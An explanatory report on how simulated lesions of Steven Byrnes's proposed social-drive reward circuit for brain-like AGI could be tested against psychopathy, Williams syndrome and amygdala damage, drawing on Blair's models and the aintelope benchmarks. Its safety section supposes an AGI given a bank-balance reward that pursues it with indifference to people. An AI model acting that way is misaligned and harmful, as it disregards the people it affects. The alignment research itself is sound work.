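# Simulated Lesions of Artificial Social Drives: Testing Circuit Proposals Against Psychopathy, Williams Syndrome and Amygdala Damage

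## What damaging a simulated social drive is meant to test

To simulate a lesion, researchers remove, weaken or distort one part of a computer model and then test how the model behaves. The method borrows from neuropsychology, where researchers infer how the healthy brain works by studying people whose brains have been changed by injury, disease or missing DNA. Some AI safety researchers hope to describe the innate circuits behind human compassion, approval-seeking and spite precisely enough to build them into an artificial agent. An experimenter could test such a circuit by damaging one part of it and checking whether the agent loses and keeps the same abilities as people with a known condition.

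Three conditions look suitable. Psychopathy is a personality condition that combines callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition caused by the deletion of about 25 to 28 genes on chromosome 7, and people with it approach strangers unusually readily. The third is damage to the amygdala, a temporal lobe structure that helps people learn what is threatening or important. Each condition has a clinical profile, a list of the abilities patients have lost, kept or gained, with effect sizes where known.

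### Reward functions and innate drives

The agents in such an experiment would be programs that learn by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning based on trial and error. An agent observes the state s of its surroundings and chooses an action a. The surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a numerical reward given by a reward function R(s, a). The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The programmer writes R but does not specify the behaviour, which results from R, the surroundings and the agent's own experience.

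This makes the reward function the natural place to look for something like an instinct. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, develops the comparison in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In its third part, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2022) notes that one learning algorithm can master chess under one reward and Go under another. He thinks that human and squirrel brains also run vaguely similar learning algorithms, and that much of the difference in what they learn comes from what the brainstem rewards. In his example, which he calls oversimplified, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

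An innate drive here means a built-in mechanism that produces reward or punishment, such as hunger or pain. A social drive is an innate drive that responds to other individuals or to what they seem to feel. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because a person first has to learn what debt is. An experimenter removes a drive by editing R, but removing a learned want requires changing what the agent has already learned, so there is no reason to expect the two changes to produce the same behaviour.

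### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, according to whether they have to learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It begins life with random settings and produces useless output until experience tunes it. In the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the genome hard-codes specific rules. His model case is a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus. When an animal is under-nourished, these neurons make it hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. He expects social drives to have circuits of roughly this kind.

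The amygdala falls on the learning side of this line. On Byrnes's account, a person without an amygdala still has their drives but has lost one of the places where the brain learns which thoughts should trigger them. A simple lesion test that deletes the agent's reward for other people's happiness would therefore be the wrong model of amygdala damage, even if the resulting behaviour looked right.

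*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, praises the division as a remarkable synthesis. Its author had long suspected that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions. Byrnes himself is more guarded. In *Conclusion*, the last part of the series, he lists checking his own neuroscience as an open research problem and says that if the claims fail, readers should throw out the rest of the series too.

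### Why pseudocode, and why for AI safety

In the same post, Byrnes gives five stars out of five to a programme he calls reverse-engineering human social instincts. He separates two questions: how the brain learns from reward, and what exactly the brain rewards. Researchers can study the first with cheese and electric shocks, without knowing what else a rat finds rewarding. He has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the first question and practically none that directly address the second.

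According to Byrnes (2024) in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an answer to the second question would ideally be "legible pseudocode", a description close to a computer program that a person can still read. It would have to fit observed behaviour, make evolutionary sense and explain how neurons carry it out. Without a circuit specification, meaning a description of a drive's parts and connections that is exact enough to program, there is nothing definite to damage.

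Social drives are harder to specify genetically than hunger. The hypothalamus can respond to signals from the body, but the thought that an acquaintance considers one stupid exists only as a pattern of activity in the cortex, built from concepts learned during a person's lifetime. Genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent that thought. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* treats it as the main puzzle that evolution had to solve. The circuit he later proposed is largely an attempt to solve it.

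The safety argument concerns a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would have the breadth of human intelligence and learn the way a brain does. Its programmers could write any reward function into its source code. Byrnes expects that by default they would choose one with no human counterpart, such as a reward for a growing bank balance, and that the AGI would pursue it with indifference to people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes human social drives as a starting point for something better, though he does not want a faithful copy. He describes four social rewards and would keep two of them, pleasure at friends' happiness and pleasure at their approval. He would leave out the hostile counterparts, pleasure at an enemy's suffering and pleasure at provoking an enemy.

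Byrnes's scheme fits four social drives into one algorithmic framework, in which the two hostile drives are the two friendly ones with the sign reversed. A developer who leaves out two of the four is therefore lesioning the set, and needs to know what else the omission removes. Clinical cases provide evidence about that and about whether the specification is right. Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the 2024 post goes on. He regards the background as rock-solid, but the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

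### The test, step by step

The experiment would run as follows.

1. Specify the circuit. Write out its parts and connections, with the inputs and outputs of each part and its effect on reward.
2. Raise an intact agent among other agents, and confirm that it develops the social behaviour that the circuit is supposed to produce.
3. Damage one part. Delete it, weaken it or reverse its sign, and change nothing else.
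4. Raise a new agent with the damage present from the start, as in a genetic condition, or damage the grown agent and test it again, as in an adult brain injury.
5. Give both agents the same battery of tests, record what the damaged one has lost, kept and gained, and compare that pattern with a clinical profile.

The timing of the damage, chosen in the fourth step, can change the result. An agent that developed with a reward for others' happiness has learned habits of helping that may outlast the reward for some time, while an agent that never had the reward may never form them.

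In the fifth step, the experimenter hopes to find a dissociation, in which one ability fails while another survives. Suppose a car's dashboard lights come on but its starter motor will not turn the engine. The starter may be broken, but a weak battery would produce the same symptoms, because a starter draws far more current than a dashboard light. A weak battery would not explain a second car whose starter works but whose dashboard lights don't. Together, the two cars form a double dissociation, in which each case loses the ability that the other keeps. Psychologists have long considered this pattern better evidence for separate mechanisms than a single dissociation, although experiments on damaged artificial networks have complicated even that inference.

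For social drives, the two abilities that most need separating are both called "empathy" in everyday speech. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another individual feels or thinks, while affective empathy is being moved by what they feel. Psychopathy is commonly described as reducing affective empathy but leaving cognitive empathy intact. If that description holds, an agent with the matching damage should still predict accurately that a companion is in distress, but should do less about it when helping brings no other benefit. An agent that could no longer recognise the distress would be a poor match, even if it behaved callously.

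### Why failures say more than kindness

Ordinary kindness is weak evidence for any particular circuit, because very different designs can produce it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) gives a small example in which two agents live on a grid with a single food tile. Only one can eat at a time, and an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets the other eat. Agents that moved at random averaged a total score of about −87. Hand-written rules with no learning reached 41.5, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model given only instructions and a record of earlier play, reached 11.35 in a single trial. These totals also count feeding, hunger and movement, so they do not measure sharing alone. Still, neither of the two higher-scoring designs had a built-in compassion circuit, and an observer who saw only the turn-taking could not have told how they worked inside.

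A selective failure rules out more than a general one. If a battery tests six abilities and scores each as lost or spared, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns. A specification that predicts the right pattern in advance would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing so by luck if all the patterns were equally likely. The actual chance is higher because related abilities tend to fail together, and it rises further if the experimenter can try different kinds of damage until one fits.

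Byrnes proposes that compassion, spite and the wish to be liked all come from the same circuit. Destroying a part on which all three depend should then abolish all three, a prediction that a designer could not check by looking only at healthy people. A patient with plenty of spite and no compassion would need a different explanation, perhaps damage to whatever mechanism sorts other people into friends and enemies.

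Byrnes already reasons informally from disorders. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that social instincts cannot be necessary for general intelligence, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and understand the world perfectly well. He bases this partly on his acquaintance with a couple of such people. In the post on symbol grounding, he argues that the drive to feel liked is apparently absent in some psychopaths, which suggests it is innate, since innate drives vary between people more than universally useful learned habits do. Both arguments have the form of a dissociation, but neither includes measurements.

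The test also bears on a rival view, which holds that evolution supplied only a few general drives, such as curiosity and a taste for control, along with some innate capacity for empathy and anger, and that status-seeking, guilt and revenge develop from these through learning. If so, most lesions to the reward function should impair several social feelings, and a deficit in only one should be hard to produce. Byrnes is open to a short list of innate circuits but leans towards a longer one.

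### The aintelope project

The project closest to this programme began in June 2022, when three members of an effective altruism group in Hamburg took up Byrnes's call. Their announcement that August, *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"* (2022), reported a toy world, a simple reinforcement-learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. The team wanted to show first that a few instincts could shape complex behaviour and shorten training, and then that a few could produce prosocial behaviour in groups. The team did not plan any lesions, but a working version would have supplied the intact agent that a lesion study needs.

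The aintelope project did not get that far in print. The *aintelope project update* of February 2024 describes a project that relied on volunteers until September 2023, with hackathons, code clean-ups, a policy on hazardous information and work on agents with several instincts at once. It gives no figures on whether any instinct shaped behaviour. Two members, including Roland Pihlakas, then received funding from the Foresight Institute. Pihlakas's food-sharing test belongs to a suite of eight main benchmarks that grew up around the project. In *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, an undated interview, aintelope's managing director explains that the team began with its own experiments but later decided to build a toolkit for other researchers to test their agents.

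The November 2025 version of the benchmark results suggests that lesion experiments on agents of this kind would be difficult. In one task, the agent must keep its food level within a healthy range. Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms in several configurations for about a million steps per run. When the layout of the grid varied, all of them scored between −90 and −93, about the same as random movement, while hand-written rules scored 8.2. They did no better at sharing food under those conditions. An agent that cannot manage its own hunger has no normal social behaviour for a lesion to disrupt, so the experiment would stall at its second step. Pihlakas also found that some learners did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. With only a handful of runs, an experimenter could easily mistake one of those failures for the effect of a lesion.

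The food-sharing score is also simpler than a social drive as Byrnes understands it. The environment awards a point when the other agent eats, regardless of what that agent feels, so nothing in the setup has to infer a feeling from behaviour.

Aintelope has since moved to another subject. The Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke* lists Aintelope's 2026 project as a method for finding agents inside complex systems without assuming where they are. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a first implementation, which searches unlabelled data for clusters of variables that behave like a bounded agent. Its simulated agents are simple controllers with no social instincts.

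No published study, by aintelope or anyone else, has taken a specified social drive through all five steps. Byrnes has continued to develop his specification on paper, and the third version of a preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* appeared in May 2026.

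## Writing down a social-drive circuit so that single parts can be damaged

Byrnes describes his circuit in prose and diagrams, so a programmer must turn it into code before damaging any part of it. The version to use is the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in which he rewrote the central sections to fix errors. He considers the innate detectors and the learned predictors rock-solid and feels "pretty good" about the step for reading another person's feelings, but he regards the finished compassion/spite circuit as speculative.

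### From noticing a person to reading a feeling

The circuit starts with innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to signs of another member of the same species, such as faces, voices and touch. They work on crude patterns, so they sometimes fire at the wrong thing. Byrnes is confident that they exist because practically every animal has innate ways of mating with, fighting or raising members of its own species, and so needs an innate way to recognize them.

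When a detector fires, it triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. Until April 2026 he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, but he now thinks of it as a fast, involuntary reaction, like a startle. The reflex turns attention towards the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from signals from one's own body. Byrnes thinks people don't notice these gaps because attention jumps quickly and awareness feels more continuous than it is.

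People also react to someone who is not in the room. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small supervised learners that take current thoughts as input and learn to forecast an innate reaction, using the reaction itself as the correct answer. After a few encounters with spiders, hearing that there is one behind the sofa makes the predictor fire, and its output can set off the jittery feeling by itself. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex.

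The hard step is working out what the other person feels. Byrnes uses a predictor for this that he now calls an interoceptive concept finder (interoception is the sense of the state of one's own body). The cortex forms concepts for a person's own feelings but does not label them, and the predictor learns which concepts go with actual pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train to find out what a network's internal activity represents.

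This predictor learns only while the person is attending to their own body. Byrnes gives no equation, but a standard learning rule for one concept would be

Δw = η · m · (u − w·c) · c

where c is 1 when the concept is active and 0 otherwise, u is the feeling the person really has, w is the strength of the learned link and η is a small learning rate. The switch m is 1 during attention to one's own body and 0 at other times.

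If a colleague, Zoe, frowns, the observer's face detector fires, and the reflex briefly cuts off the observer's own body signals. The concept of displeasure still becomes active, because the observer has learned to associate it with frowning. The predictor responds as it would if the observer were displeased. A gate that opens only during the reflex then passes this output on as information about Zoe. The observer does not have to take Zoe's point of view or share her mood for longer than that instant.

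The switch m protects the link from being unlearned. If learning never stopped, and the concept of displeasure was activated by one's own displeasure 20 per cent of the time and by somebody else's the other 80 per cent, the concept would usually be active without the feeling, and w would settle near 0.2 instead of 1. The 0.2 figure is derived here, but Byrnes includes the switch to prevent this kind of unlearning. If the switch broke in a grown agent, the agent's sympathy would be normal at first and then fade over many encounters.

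Only feelings can enter the circuit this way. The brainstem has innate signals for pleasure, pain and body temperature, but none for saxophones, so the knowledge that Zoe is looking at a saxophone cannot directly trigger a social drive. We would therefore learn little about this circuit by testing whether an agent knows what its companion can see.

### The reward formula

Put together, the parts give a short program:

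```
at each moment:
    g = 1 if innate_detectors(senses) or person_predictor(thought) fires, else 0
    if g = 1:
        attend to the person; ignore own body signals

    p = pleasure_predictor(active feeling concepts)   # -1 to +1
    if attending to own body signals:
        train pleasure_predictor on own actual pleasure

    f = friend_or_enemy(person)                       # -1 enemy, +1 friend
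    a = own_arousal(person)                           # 0 or more

    social_reward = g * a * f * p
```

The last line is the formula for the reward:

R_social = g · a · f · p

Here g is the gate, p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, and f is the friend/enemy parameter. The observer's own physiological arousal, a, is a brief jump in alertness when they recognise someone. Byrnes treats it as a measure of how much is at stake in the encounter.

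His own example is a boss and a neighbour, both of whom count as friends. Both might have f = 0.5 and seem displeased, with p = −0.8. If the boss produces arousal of 2 and the neighbour 0.5, the boss's displeasure reduces the observer's reward by 0.8 units and the neighbour's reduces it by 0.2. An equally displeased rival with f = −0.5 who also produces arousal of 2 increases it by 0.8.

The product is an interpretation of Byrnes's diagrams. He says that an enemy reverses the sign and that arousal scales the result, but he does not say whether a close friend counts for more than a casual one. He also doubts that arousal only multiplies, because very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which he describes as being overwhelmed. A fuller formula would need an extra negative term for this.

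The largest gap is how to calculate f. Byrnes leaves this to other instincts, though he suggests that good experiences in someone's company shift that person towards "friend". He expects the brain to use two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as it does for hunger and fullness. A programmer would have to invent the rule for updating f, and a lesion study would then test that rule along with Byrnes's circuit.

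### Four rewards from one circuit

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer. A friend's happiness produces sympathy reward if the friend is thinking about something else, and approval reward if the friend is thinking about the observer. An enemy's suffering produces schadenfreude reward if the enemy is thinking about something else, and provocation reward, which makes picking a fight attractive, if the enemy is thinking about the observer.

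The formula has no term for what the other person is thinking about. Byrnes argues that it does not need one, because the circuit fires hardest when the other person makes eye contact, says "hey" or joins in a conversation, and at those moments they are nearly always thinking about the observer. Learning then attaches value to whatever the observer was thinking just before the reward, such as "Zoe is pleased with me", so the same reward that produces compassion also produces a wish to be liked.

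Byrnes calls it elegant that one circuit produces both sympathy and approval-seeking, but he sees no prior reason to expect it and says there could as easily have been two, three or seven circuits. If he is right about the single circuit, deleting a term from the formula cannot remove approval-seeking without affecting sympathy. The balance between them depends on when the circuit fires. In one of his examples, Phoebe barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts to eye contact, so she cares more about being liked than about other people's welfare. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse. They respond readily to a distant voice but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so the circuit seldom fires while someone is thinking about them.

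That complicates the search for a double dissociation. Two agents that run the same formula and differ only in the sensitivity of their detectors could develop opposite profiles, one eager for approval but with little compassion, the other compassionate but indifferent to approval. Byrnes introduces Phoebe to explain why the two drives seem to him to vary somewhat independently among the people he meets.

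Byrnes sketches a separate circuit for the drive to feel feared, which he connects with seeking dominance. It uses the same gate and arousal signal, but it responds to signs of fear or submission and has no friend/enemy term. We can therefore also derive the prediction that an agent with f fixed at zero should still enjoy intimidating others.

### What damage to each part should do

*Social drives 1* gives five ways in which sympathy can fail in ordinary people, which is close to a list of lesions. They may not be thinking about the sufferer, or they may look without seeing a person, for instance when staring at a deformity. Both leave g at 0. They may regard the sufferer as an enemy, which makes f negative, or as unimportant, which shrinks a. Or they may believe that the sufferer is doing fine, which makes p wrong. These failures are temporary and occur in people whose circuits work, whereas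 permanent damage could also change how an agent develops.

The table gives one kind of damage for each part. Predictions marked "derived" follow from the circuit as written, but Byrnes has not made them.

| Part | Damage | Expected effect on behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors of people | Remove only the detector for eye contact | The agent works less for approval, while its sympathy for people it notices in other ways survives | Derived |
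| Social attention reflex, g | Hold at 0 | All four rewards vanish; hunger, pain and knowledge of others' feelings remain | Derived |
| Learned predictor of that reflex | Remove | The agent responds to people who are present but not to the thought of absent ones | Derived |
| Switch of attention away from own body | Remove, but leave the gate working | The agent mistakes its own mood for the other person's, so when content it ignores a companion's distress | Derived |
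| Signal that the other seems pleased or displeased, p | Remove the predictor that supplies it | All four rewards vanish; the agent can still report what others feel but is worse at foreseeing how its own plans will feel | Derived |
| Friend/enemy parameter, f | Hold at a positive value | Sympathy and approval remain; schadenfreude and provocation disappear | Byrnes |
| Arousal, a | Lower it throughout | All four rewards weaken while hunger keeps its normal strength; sympathy falls further than approval | Byrnes, the last part tentatively |

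Several rows predict an agent that knows what others feel but does not care, whether because the gate stays shut, the pleasure predictor is missing or arousal is very low. Finding intact cognitive empathy without affective empathy would therefore show that the circuit had a fault, but further tests would be needed to locate it. A low-arousal agent should still react a little to somebody extremely intimidating. An agent without the pleasure predictor should not, but it should keep the taste for being feared, which depends on a different predictor. An agent with the gate shut should show neither response. All three predictions are derivations.

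To remove the friend/enemy parameter f, the experimenter has to pick a value to replace it. With f at 0, the agent gets no reward from this circuit, and with f at +1, it wishes everybody well. Byrnes sees a permanently positive f as an easy way to leave out the hostile rewards. But he worries that an agent that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the agent would learn to read feelings from its own. So he leans towards keeping spite at a very low level, or perhaps only during training.

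Sympathy can also make people seem unsympathetic, because thinking about a suffering friend is unpleasant and looking away stops that feeling as surely as helping does. Byrnes thinks that people keep looking partly because they like to imagine that others admire their compassion. An agent that lost approval reward but kept its sympathy might therefore turn away from suffering more often and help less. This prediction is also an inference, and an experimenter could test it by recording where the agent looks as well as whether it helps.

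### Where the parts might sit in the brain

To compare a damaged agent with a patient, the experimenter needs to know which part of the circuit the patient has lost. Byrnes proposes that the brain has at least two predictors of arousal. One takes in sights, sounds and other information from outside the body, and he guesses that it sits in the amygdala. The other is an interoceptive concept finder. An earlier version of the paper put it somewhere in medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, two regions near the midline of the brain. The May 2026 version adds a "maybe", lists the insula, the precuneus and part of the nucleus accumbens as alternatives, and ends with "I really don't know".

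That earlier version also explains what each predictor does, using an example in which Zoe is now a tyrannical boss. The predictor that attends to the outside world learns that her approach means stress for the observer, and raises the observer's arousal before she speaks. The interoceptive predictor does not use that history but responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

This implies, though Byrnes doesn't say so, that a patient without an amygdala should lose the learned sense that Zoe is intimidating but still register her distress. Innate causes of arousal, such as eye contact or another person's height, should keep working. In the formula, *a* would vary less from one person to the next, while *p* would stay intact. Byrnes names the amygdala as a possible site for short-term predictors in general, so real damage to it would probably be less selective and could affect several rows of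 the table at once.

### Weak arousal and psychopathy

The paper takes its clinical example from autism. It comes closest to discussing psychopathy in a footnote, where Byrnes guesses that people with constitutionally weak arousal responses, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, will have a higher ratio of status drive to compassion. He adds that he did not check this and that the prediction is not strong.

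The formula alone does not produce that ratio. If weak arousal halves *a* in every encounter, it halves approval and sympathy alike. The ratio changes only if faint signals drop out, as they do for Phoebe. Suppose that eye contact produces arousal of 10 and a distant voice 4, and that the circuit subtracts a threshold of 2 before responding. The normal responses are 8 and 2. Halving the arousal gives 3 and 0, so approval reward shrinks by more than half and sympathy reward disappears. The numbers and the threshold are this report's own derivation, but without the threshold, a program would not reproduce Byrnes's prediction.

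He does discuss psychopathy elsewhere, usually under the name sociopathy. He thinks that a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder covers two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and the other with constitutionally low arousal. His theory of the second group is that arousal multiplies the compassion/spite circuit, so low arousal weakens all the social rewards that come from it. Most other innate drives, such as hunger, do not pass through the multiplier and keep their normal strength. He uses this to explain why sociopaths appeal so freely for pity, since the tactic works and they feel little of the disapproval that would deter others.

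This theory sits awkwardly with an idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Byrnes finds it more elegant to suppose that arousal amplifies everything, making all good things better and all bad things worse. The two versions are

R_total = R_other + a · g · f · p

R_total = a · (R_other + g · f · p)

where R_other stands for hunger, pain and the rest. Under the first, lowering a makes other people matter less in comparison with food. Under the second, lowering a by the same factor everywhere shrinks all rewards together, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. An ideal learner with uniformly low arousal would behave just like a normal one. So his account of psychopathy needs the first version, or something close to it. This too is a derivation, and simulated agents could test it cheaply.

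Byrnes dislikes calling such differences deficits and prefers to think of a dial at an unusual setting. In a simulation, that means lowering *a* and leaving its term in place. But he uses this dial to explain a lot. He has tentatively traced narcissistic personality disorder to unusually strong arousal on receiving attention, and autism to arousal so strong that a person avoids attention. In the discussion under *Social drives 1*, he says he could easily explain the result of almost any psychological experiment with his theory, whichever way it came out. A simulation leaves less room for this if the experimenter fixes the code and the predictions before running it.

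### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

The psychologist James Blair has proposed two rival accounts of what is missing in psychopathy. The first, from 1995, is that psychopaths may lack a violence inhibition mechanism. In many social species, an animal stops attacking when its victim makes a gesture of submission, and Blair suggested that signs of distress have a similar effect on humans. *The Psychopath*, Metapsychology's review of his later book, describes the mechanism as innate and shared by many mammals.

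The mechanism also lets children learn an aversion to harming others. If a child hits another child and the victim cries, the crying stops the attack and is unpleasant to see. The child comes to associate hitting with that unpleasantness, until the thought of hitting is unpleasant by itself. Without the mechanism, an agent should therefore keep attacking a distressed victim and never learn to find harm aversive. Most children also judge that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, but that wearing the wrong clothes would not be. Blair predicted that psychopaths would fail to make this distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, and Blair's early tests supported the prediction.

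In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, Blair and Morton (1995) objected to the psychologist Linda Mealey's argument that sociopaths have underaroused nervous systems. They called the evidence equivocal at best. They also questioned why low arousal would matter, since the argument assumes that children learn morality through punishment. They saw no evidence for that, and said that attention to the victim seemed to teach morality better.

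The first objection also applies to Byrnes's theory, but the second does not, because in his theory arousal scales a social reward and plays no part in learning from punishment. He is equally doubtful about punishment by parents, and predicts that a psychopath raised entirely on praise and encouragement would still be a psychopath.

Blair and Byrnes disagree more deeply about what has to be innate. Blair treats sad and fearful expressions as unconditioned stimuli, which affect an observer without prior learning. Byrnes proposes innate detectors for people but not for their emotions, which the observer must learn to recognise. He argues that innate responses to facial expressions cannot be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He allows that rats might have something simpler, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

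### Blair's amygdala model

Blair then developed a broader account centred on the amygdala, which became known as the integrated emotion systems model. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, starts from aversive conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus such as a tone comes to produce fear because it precedes something unpleasant. One set of units stands for sensory cortex and another for the amygdala. Connections between them grow stronger when units on both sides are active together, a rule known as Hebbian learning. In simplified symbols,

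y = h · (w·x + k·u)

Δw = η · x · y

where x is the activity produced by the tone, u is the unpleasant event, y is the response of an amygdala unit and w is the strength of the connection.

Blair lists three possible faults. Too little information about unpleasant events may reach the amygdala (low k), the amygdala's neurons may respond weakly (low h), or the connections may not change readily (low η). He thought researchers were unlikely to tell the three apart soon, and that in practice all of them would impair conditioning. A simulation can separate them by damaging an agent that has already learned to fear the tone. Lowering k or η leaves w unchanged, so the old fear survives at first, whereas lowering h weakens it at once. Blair does not describe this test, but it follows from his description of the faults.

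In this model, a victim's distress is one more unpleasant event, so failing to learn from it is part of a general failure to learn from unpleasant events. An agent with a damaged amygdala module should be slow to learn that a tone predicts a shock, and poor at passive avoidance, which means learning to withhold a response that brings punishment. Its handling of words should also change, because a healthy amygdala boosts the processing of emotional words and lets people recognise them faster than neutral ones.

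Blair gives another job to the orbital frontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Units there compare the outcome the amygdala leads the agent to expect with the actual outcome. They also help the agent switch responses when a rewarded response starts to bring punishment. Damage to either region should impair this switching, but only damage to the amygdala should also impair simple conditioning.

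James Blair's model differs from older theories that blamed psychopathy on a lack of fear. As K. S. Blair and colleagues (2006) point out, those theories predict poor learning from punishment but normal or even superior choices when reward is involved. In James Blair's model, the amygdala strengthens learning after reward and suppresses it after punishment, so a fault in the amygdala should affect responses to both. James Blair later argued that psychopathy impairs decisions based on reinforcement in general, including moral decisions.

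### Where the predicted lesions differ

All three accounts can produce an agent that understands distress but is unmoved by it. Blair (2005) argues that psychopathy fits this pattern, impairing one specific form of emotional empathy and sparing cognitive empathy. An experimenter has to look at other abilities to choose between the accounts. In the table below, "derived" again marks predictions that the theory's author has not made.

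| Test | Byrnes: lower arousal | Blair: remove violence inhibition | Blair: weaken the amygdala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that a tone predicts a shock | Normal, if arousal multiplies only social reward (derived) | Normal (derived) | Impaired |
| Wanting to be liked | Weak | Unchanged (derived) | Slower to learn what wins approval (derived) |
| Enjoying an enemy's suffering | Weak | Unchanged or stronger (derived) | No clear prediction |
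| Judging harm differently from rule-breaking | No clear prediction | Impaired | Impaired |

Conditioning with a tone and a shock is the most practical test, because it involves no other agent and researchers already know how to run it on people. If patients with psychopathy condition poorly, that is evidence against damage confined to a social circuit. It would not completely rule out low arousal as an explanation, since Byrnes's more general version of the multiplier might also affect how strongly a shock registers.

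The two accounts also differ on timing. In Byrnes's theory, a learned desire lasts only while it continues to predict reward, so an adult agent that lost the circuit should soon stop caring about its friends. In Blair's, the agent has already learned to find harming others unpleasant, and that association could persist after the mechanism that produced it is gone. Both predictions are derived from the theories, and the speed of the decline would depend on the learning rates the programmer chose.

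The accounts differ even for undamaged agents. In Byrnes's circuit, an enemy's distress is rewarding, so a healthy agent that is winning a fight has a reason to continue. Blair's mechanism has no friend/enemy term, so the same distress should make a healthy agent stop. An experimenter could test this before damaging anything.

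## Psychopathy: what is lost, what is spared and what is disputed

To choose between Byrnes's low-arousal account and Blair's two accounts, an experimenter needs a reliable description of people with psychopathy. Several experiments roughly support the usual description, that they know what others feel but don't care, though the loss of feeling is smaller than this suggests and the knowledge is not fully intact. Some research also suggests that people with psychopathy can respond to others' feelings but seldom do unless asked.

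### The checklist behind the diagnosis

Most researchers identify psychopathy using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their institutional file and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, so the maximum is 40. Researchers usually treat 30 or more as high psychopathy and 20 or less as low. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of high psychopathy at about 1.2 per cent of adults and up to 25 per cent of prisoners.

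Eight of the items form Factor 1, which covers manipulation, lying, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Ten form Factor 2, which covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility, poor self-control and crime. A person can score much higher on one factor than on the other, and the total doesn't show this. Among the prisoners in Radecki's study, Factor 1 scores ran from 8 to 16 in the high-psychopathy group and from 0 to 12 in the low group. Some men in the high group therefore scored lower for callousness and manipulation than some in the low group, and reached a total of 30 largely through impulsiveness and crime.

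Where a study reports the factors separately, Factor 1 is the better target, because a simulated agent has no criminal record and damage to a social drive should show up mainly in Factor 1. However, one of the Factor 1 items is "callous/lack of empathy", so a rater has already judged a person's empathy before the experiment begins. A correlation between Factor 1 and an empathy questionnaire is therefore partly circular.

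### Knowing without caring

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want or feel, overlaps with cognitive empathy. In 1996, Blair and colleagues tested it by asking 25 psychopaths and 25 comparison participants, all from prisons or other forensic settings, to interpret stories. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) lists this as one of three studies in which adult psychopaths could take another person's perspective.

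Jones and colleagues then ran an experiment that suits a lesion study unusually well because it included a group with the opposite problem. They tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 had serious conduct problems and high teacher ratings for callousness, 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, 21 were autistic and 31 were comparison boys from mainstream schools.

When the boys imagined hurting another boy to get something they wanted, the callous boys said they would care less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did. When the imagined aggression was retaliation, the groups did not differ significantly on this question. The callous boys also expected to feel less fear in frightening situations, averaging 2.28 on a four-point scale against 2.90 for the comparison boys and 3.09 for the autistic boys. The boys who had conduct problems without callousness did not differ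 significantly from the comparison boys on any measure, which suggests that conduct problems alone do not explain the callous boys' answers.

The callous boys did better than the autistic boys on theory of mind. In one task, a boy hides some chocolate without knowing that a girl has seen him through the window, and the participant has to say where the boy thinks she will look. The autistic boys averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and every callous boy scored 14. The callous boys had done worse on feeling, as measured by the fear scores, so the two results together form a double dissociation. *Dissecting empathy*, a study of 110 British adults from the general population, found a similar contrast between its measures of psychopathic and autistic traits.

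The chocolate task was too easy to prove much, however, because the comparison boys also scored close to the maximum. Jones and colleagues also used a harder task, in which the boys described cartoons of two triangles that seem to trick or coax each other. The comparison boys averaged 13.75 for recognising the triangles' intentions, the callous boys 12.26 and the autistic boys 11.19. The difference between the callous and comparison boys was not statistically significant, but the callous boys' average was closer to the autistic boys' average than to the comparison boys'. With groups this small, a real deficit could easily go undetected.

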